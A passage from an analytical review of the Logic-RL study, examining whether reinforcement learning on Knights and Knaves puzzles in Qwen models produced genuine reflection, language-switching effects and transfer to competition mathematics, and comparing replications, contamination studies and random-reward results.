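The pilot study also offers an explanation for the sudden growth in length that others had taken for an aha moment. In its experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on countdown puzzles, with a reward of 0 for an unreadable answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong one and 1 for a right one. Until step 88, the model mostly learned to write readable answers, which brought the 0.1. Long, rambling answers disappeared and the average length dropped. After that, the model could increase its reward only by answering correctly, which took more retries, so the answers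 grew longer again. In this account, the growth began because the model had exhausted the easier reward, not because anything new appeared at step 88.

Xie and colleagues use "emergent" for behavior that was absent from the training puzzles. That description is accurate but not very informative, since the puzzles came with answers and no reasoning. In one place they also say that the model's hesitation was "absent in pre-training". Their own observation at step 10 makes this doubtful, as does the pilot study, which found reflection in the closely related Qwen2.5-7B base model. "Emergent" is easier to defend if it means that training made an existing behavior more frequent and perhaps more effective.

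Testing whether reflection became more effective would require comparing the model's first conclusion with its final one. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about videos. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $\rho$ the share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs, and $\delta$ the share of right ones that it spoils. The final accuracy is then

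$$a(1-\delta) + (1-a)\rho = \rho + a(1-\rho-\delta)$$

With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.1$, raising first-answer accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 raises final accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.70. Improving first-answer accuracy helps less as the model gets better at repairing its mistakes. In the video experiments, reflection lowered accuracy on balance before reinforcement learning and raised it afterward, while first-answer accuracy stayed flat.

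Xie and colleagues don't separate the answers that reflection corrected from those it spoiled, so it's unclear how much of the rise to 0.89 came from reflection. Reflection can spoil correct answers even in a trained model. Qwen Pilot trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the R1-Zero pattern and often saw what it calls an "Oops Moment", in which the model reached the right result, double-checked it, and then abandoned it.

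### Words that went with higher and lower scores

Xie and colleagues also compared the rewards of answers with and without certain words. Answers with "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored significantly higher, and those with "wait" or "yet" also scored higher. Answers with "recheck" scored lower. So did those with "reevaluate", without the hyphen, but the model almost never used that spelling, so this result probably rests on very few answers.

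Logic-RL states that "recheck" markedly diminishes reasoning ability, but also suggests that the word signals uncertainty. The claim that it signals uncertainty is much easier to defend, because hard puzzles could cause both the rechecking and the low scores. Suppose that a model solves 95% of small puzzles and 60% of large ones, whether or not it writes "recheck". It uses the word in 10% of its answers to small puzzles and 50% of its answers to large ones. With equal numbers of small and large puzzles, 66% of the answers containing "recheck" would be right, compared with 83% of the others.

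Yang and colleagues did a larger analysis of the same kind. They took a model trained with GRPO on these puzzles and sampled 8 answers to each of 500 test puzzles, 4,000 in all. They then compared each answer's reward with how often it used words from each of six groups.

| Went with higher reward | Went with lower reward |
|---|---|
| Analysis: "analyze", "consider", "check", "examine" | Conclusion: "so", "thus", "therefore" |
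| References to a person's "statement" | Assumption: "assume", "if … then" |
| Cause: "since", "because", "given that" | Assertion: "must be", "definite" |

The positive result for "check" fits with Logic-RL's for "verify". The same problem applies to the table as a whole, though, so it doesn't establish that careful analysis works better than hasty assertion. Trying someone as a knight and then as a knave requires assumptions, so words like "assume" are unlikely to harm the reasoning, and larger puzzles need more of them. "If … then" also occurs in many of the puzzle statements, which the model tends to repeat. Yang and colleagues add that their improved training methods produced models that used more of the words on the left and fewer of those on the right, but this doesn't show whether the words helped.

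Comparing answers to the same problem is fairer because it rules out problem difficulty as an explanation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers from R1-Zero to each of a set of MATH problems and compared those with and without self-reflection. For nearly half of the problems, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without. But the model may reflect more on attempts that have already gone wrong, which would hide some of the benefit of reflection.

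### Chinese words in English reasoning

The trained model frequently switched to Chinese while reasoning, though its final answers stayed in English. Xie and colleagues listed this in the first release as an enhanced feature, "Multilingual Switching". They later found that answers containing certain Chinese words generally scored lower. In the paper, they conclude that language mixing hinders reasoning and call for a penalty against it, but in the closing discussion they suggest that deliberate switching might help.

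In the paper's example of language switching, the model changes to Chinese partway through a 6-person puzzle and supposes that Jacob is a knight, which would make Benjamin a knave and Sophia a knight. It then relies on Benjamin's statement to show that Evelyn is a knight, although it has just concluded that Benjamin is a liar. It ends up with three knights and three knaves. In the correct solution everyone except Jacob is a knight, so four of the six identifications in the Chinese passage are wrong.

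Neither the one bad example nor the lower average scores show that switching to Chinese caused the errors. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied QwQ-32B-preview, another Qwen reasoning model, and found that it sometimes switched languages entirely when it ran into difficulty or noticed a mistake. If Logic-RL's model did the same, answers containing Chinese would score lower on average even if switching were harmless or slightly useful. However, QwQ mixed languages in only 0.6% of its answers to English questions, compared with 77.4% of its answers to Chinese ones.

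The kind of switching may also matter. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) rated how accurate and how fluent models' switches were, and found that performance correlated positively with accuracy but negatively with fluency.

To test whether switching languages affects accuracy, researchers have to change how much a model switches and measure the effect. DeepSeek did this when it rewarded R1 for staying in one language, and reported that performance got slightly worse. Logic-RL's correlation would suggest the opposite, although R1 is a far larger model trained on a much wider range of problems. Xie and colleagues could have run the same test on their puzzles by adding a language rule to the format reward, but they don't report doing so.

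## Did the puzzle training carry over to mathematics?

Xie and colleagues tested their model on two sets of competition problems, the AIME from 2021 to 2024 and the AMC from 2022 and 2023. The reinforcement learning used no mathematics problems, yet they report that the model improved by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the AMC. They conclude that it had developed "abstract problem-solving schemata" instead of matching patterns within one domain. In their closing discussion, however, they leave open whether the results extend to large-scale mathematics or programming.

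### Nine AIME problems instead of four

Both percentages are relative to the starting score, which was very low on the AIME. The exam is given twice a year with 15 problems each time, so four years give 120 problems, and the model solved 4 of them before the puzzle training.

| Test | Problems | Before training | After 1,500 steps | Relative gain | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
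| AIME 2021–2024 | 120 | 4 (3.3%) | 9 (7.5%) | 125% | 4.2 |
| AMC 2022–2023 | 83 | 29 (34.9%) | 40 (48.2%) | 38% | 13.3 |

The starting counts come from labels on one of the paper's charts. Multiplying them by the growth factors on another chart, 2.25 and 1.38, gives the later counts. The AMC percentages assume the widely used 83-problem version of the test.

The gain of five AIME problems could be luck. If training had made no difference, each changed result would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. If the five extra problems came from five gains and no losses, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. If they came from six gains and one loss, the chance of a result at least that good would be 1 in 16. The AMC gain of 11 is less likely to be luck. Even if it came from 16 gains and 5 losses, the chance would be about 1 in 75. The counts also rose fairly steadily during the first 1,200 steps,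 when the model solved 4, 3, 6, 6, 8 and 10 AIME problems, and 29, 34, 34, 38, 36 and 39 AMC problems. Some improvement therefore seems likely, though a small one on the AIME.

It is less clear that the improvement was in mathematics. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no extra training, solved 48.2% of an 83-problem AMC test. That is 40 problems, as many as Logic-RL's model solved after 1,500 steps. The comparison is imperfect, because Logic-RL started from the long-input variant of this model and the prompts may have differed. But Logic-RL's starting score may have been too low, and training may have partly recovered an ability the model already had. Xie and colleagues don't say which prompt they used for the mathematics problems, or how many attempts the model had at each. They also give no mathematics scores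 for the finished model, which trained for 3,600 steps.

### The nearest replication

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, came closest to repeating the experiment. They trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 Knights and Knaves puzzles, using GRPO and a prompt like R1-Zero's. A fully correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, with no separate reward for format. They then tested the models on mathematics (MATH500, AIME 2024 and countdown), coding (HumanEval and MBPP) and Zebra puzzles, where the solver fills in a grid from clues.

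| Test | Instruct, before | Instruct, after | Base, before | Base, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 10.1 | 99.1 | 17.9 | 94.3 |
| MATH500 | 69.0 | 73.2 | 56.4 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 or 10.0 |
| Countdown | 24.4 | 34.0 | 1.1 | 19.4 |
| HumanEval | 82.9 | 74.4 | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| MBPP | 62.8 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 51.8 |
| Zebra | 31.5 | 17.9 | 0.3 | 30.7 |

The instruct model's score rose on every mathematics test after the puzzle training, which supports Logic-RL's claim that the training carried over. The gains are again small in absolute terms. The model solved 21 more of the 500 problems on MATH500, and 7 instead of 4 of the 30 problems on the AIME.

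The paper reports two different AIME scores for the base model after training. One table gives 20.0, double the starting score, and another gives 10.0, which is no gain, although every other score in the two rows is identical. The averages don't show which is correct, because each is consistent with the AIME score in its own table.

The instruct model's decline on Zebra puzzles is hard to reconcile with the idea that it learned abstract problem-solving schemata. Zebra puzzles are much closer to Knights and Knaves than competition mathematics is, so a general skill at deduction should have helped with them first. Li and colleagues found that adding 2,400 grid puzzles to the training set raised the Zebra score to 36.6 and kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics. The decline therefore seems to have come from the narrow training set.

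Other training material raised the instruct model's MATH500 score by about as much as the puzzles did. It reached 72.6 after training on 10,000 mathematics problems, 72.4 after countdown and 72.0 after programming tasks, but only 69.4 after grid puzzles alone. It seems more likely that these runs taught something simple, such as finishing the working before answering or laying out the answer as the prompt requires, than that puzzles, arithmetic games and code all teach the same abstract reasoning. The base model's results varied more. Mathematics problems raised its score to 76.0 and puzzles raised it to 68.4, while code lowered it to 50.8. Puzzle training brought the base model about level with the instruct model before this extra training, so the puzzles may have partly replaced the instruction training the base model never had.

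Adding puzzles to mathematics training also helped a little. It raised the base model's average on the three mathematics tests from 47.5 to 49.7, but lowered its coding average from 64.2 to 44.9. On the Knights and Knaves puzzles, Li and colleagues got better results when they trained on the puzzle sizes in stages (97.3) than when they mixed them (94.3).

### How much depends on the prompt

Li and colleagues also tested the trained models with different prompt templates, the fixed text placed around each question. The instruct model scored 73.2 on MATH500 with the template used in training, but only 1.8 with Qwen's standard template and 3.2 with a plainer one. Its AIME score fell from 23.3 with the training template to zero with Qwen's.

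Changing the wording around a question can't remove a model's mathematical ability, so it's more likely that the model stopped giving its answers in a form the scoring program could read. Qwen's template asks for the final answer in a box, whereas the model had trained with answer tags. The trained base model was much less sensitive to the choice of template, scoring between 68.4 and 72.8 with all three.

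The same effect can inflate a gain. If an untrained model handles the test prompt badly, training on any task with that prompt can raise its mathematics score without making it better at mathematics. A before-and-after comparison is convincing only if each model gets a prompt that suits it. The same output can also get different marks depending on how the scoring program extracts answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how much of such out-of-domain gains comes from answer format, describes a safeguard in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the program has not extracted such a letter, it looks for one in the model's text.

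### Random rewards and familiar test problems

Qwen models can improve on mathematics tests even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models, which come from other developers.

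Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Once the probability has moved past the limit in either direction, further pushes in that direction have no effect, but pushes back still do. If the limit is 20%, a token whose probability is already 0.9 can't rise far enough to reach it, so only downward pushes are ever blocked. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, so on balance it becomes more likely. Training therefore reinforces the model's existing habits, some of which are useful. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers that did so grew from 65% to over 90%.

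Wu and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen2.5 had probably seen many of the test problems in its pretraining data. They generated new arithmetic problems and found that only accurate rewards produced steady improvement on them. As evidence of memorization, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites the finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

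The dispute is unresolved. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found that the clipping effect was too small to matter and that models outside the Qwen family improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data is uncontaminated because none of its datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. Even so, the model may have already seen the test problems.

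These findings apply only partly to Logic-RL. Shao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Xie and colleagues rejected because it kept writing code. Memorization also looks like a weaker explanation for the AIME gain than for gains on MATH500. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of Logic-RL's starting model, was given the first 80% of each question, it completed 44.8% of those from MATH-500 but only one of 30 from AIME 2024. But all the problems in Logic-RL's two tests are older than Qwen2.5, so they could have been in its training data.

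Logic-RL's reward was accurate, so nobody is suggesting that its puzzle scores aren't real. But a better mathematics score could have come from reinforced habits as well as from logic learned on the puzzles. Training the same model on the same puzzles with random rewards, then testing it on the AIME, would help to separate the two explanations, but Xie and colleagues report no such control. None of these studies tested Logic-RL's trained model, and there appears to be no published independent test of it on mathematics.

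### Puzzle training on a model from another family

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They started from OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a fully open model outside the Qwen family, and used no mathematics in SFT or reinforcement learning. They trained it on four kinds of grid puzzle from Simon Tatham's computer puzzle collection. The model could solve almost none of these at first, so they began with SFT on correct worked solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model. They then applied reinforcement learning with GSPO, which is related to GRPO but works with whole answers instead of single tokens.

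Their main measure was pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Single-attempt accuracy doesn't show whether training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve or enabled it to solve new ones. Suppose training raises $p$, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 0.25 to 0.75. Before training, the model would almost certainly have solved that problem within 32 attempts anyway. If $p$ instead rises from 0 to 0.05 on another problem, single-attempt accuracy barely changes, but the chance of solving it within 32 attempts rises from zero to 81%. Maniparambil and colleagues make this criticism of Logic-RL, whose AIME and AMC counts don't distinguish the two effects.

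| Training | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| SFT on puzzles | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| SFT, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, pass@32 rose from 16% to 36%. This is the best evidence here that puzzle training can extend what a model solves in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence for Logic-RL's method, which used no SFT. On AIME 2025, single-attempt accuracy rose 20.2 points before the novelty bonus was added, with 17.6 points coming from SFT and only 2.6 from ordinary reinforcement learning. The SFT examples came from a far stronger DeepSeek model, so much of the transfer may be DeepSeek's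 way of reasoning, learned through puzzles.

The researchers trained a classifier to label passages of the model's reasoning as computing, checking, backtracking and so on. On OlymMATH-Hard, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the average length of the longest unbroken chain of setup, calculation and checking. It also cut backtracking by about 80%, from 0.41 to 0.08 episodes per answer, and tentative hypotheses by 70%. They suggest that once the model usually picked the right approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives brought little reward. On hard mathematics the first approach often fails, so backtracking less does more harm. In Logic-RL, counts of reflection words rose instead, but its model had not first been trained on DeepSeek's worked solutions. Checking increased in both studies.

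The novelty bonus was an attempt to preserve backtracking. It changes the reward for a correct answer to

$$R = R_{\text{puzzle}} + 0.1\,z$$

Here $z$ measures how surprising the answer is to a frozen copy of the SFT model, compared with other correct answers to the same puzzle. The calculation uses only the 100 least expected tokens and limits $z$ to between −2 and 2. Wrong answers get no bonus. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, and pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard rose to 36%.

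The novelty model's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is less certain than the seven-point gap suggests. Both models solved 20 of the problems, the novelty model alone solved another 16, and the ordinary one alone solved 9. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favorable to the novelty model would occur about one time in nine. On those 16 problems, only 24 of the novelty model's 512 attempts succeeded, and only three of the 24 contained the backtracking patterns that are supposed to explain the gain. Maniparambil and colleagues tested one starting model and describe their analysis of the reasoning as diagnostic, not as causal proof.

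### More kinds of puzzle, and more distant subjects

Other projects have tried wider mixtures of puzzles. *SynLogic* (2025) gives each task a generator and a checking program. Training Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on this data raised scores on KOR-Bench, a logic test, by more than 8 points. Enigmata uses 36 types of puzzle, but its training also included mathematics problems, so its mathematics results can't show what the puzzles contributed.

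Such gains seem to carry over better between similar subjects. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models, not including Logic-RL's, before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on average in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in others. Gains carried over between mathematics and code, which both involve fixed logical steps, but not from these to law, finance or medicine. Knights and Knaves puzzles also involve fixed logical steps, so some transfer to mathematics would fit this pattern, but a general improvement in reasoning would not.

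### Does SFT memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

Xie and colleagues make a broader claim about transfer, that SFT memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes. Their evidence is a memorization score from the paper that introduced the puzzle dataset:

$$\text{memorization} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency})$$

Accuracy is the share of training puzzles the model solves. Consistency is the share of those solved puzzles that it still gets right after a small change to the puzzle. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and 63 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is 0.7 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.27. A model that solves 30 of the 100 and 21 of those 30 after the change has the same consistency but a score of 0.09. Scores are therefore easiest to compare between models of similar accuracy.

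The researchers changed the puzzles in two ways. The first was to replace a person's statement with a different logical expression. In the Zoey and Oliver puzzle, Zoey's "Oliver is not a knight" becomes "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight". This makes both of them knaves, so a model that had memorized the old answer would get it wrong. The second was to reverse the order of the two statements. The solution stays the same, so this tests the model's dependence on the layout of the text more than its memory of the answer.

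During supervised fine-tuning, the memorization score rose quickly while accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on new puzzles rose much higher, and the memorization score barely increased or even fell.

The comparison put SFT at a disadvantage, however. Xie and colleagues made the SFT examples by sampling answers from the original model and keeping the shortest correct ones. That model almost never solved the largest puzzles, so it could supply few good examples for them. Choosing the shortest answers would also tend to remove checking and backtracking, while reinforcement learning allowed answers to grow longer. The experiment shows that SFT on a weak model's shortest correct answers works badly, which is a much narrower conclusion than "SFT memorizes". When Maniparambil and colleagues used worked solutions from a stronger model, SFT on puzzles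 did generalize, nearly tripling single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 before any reinforcement learning.
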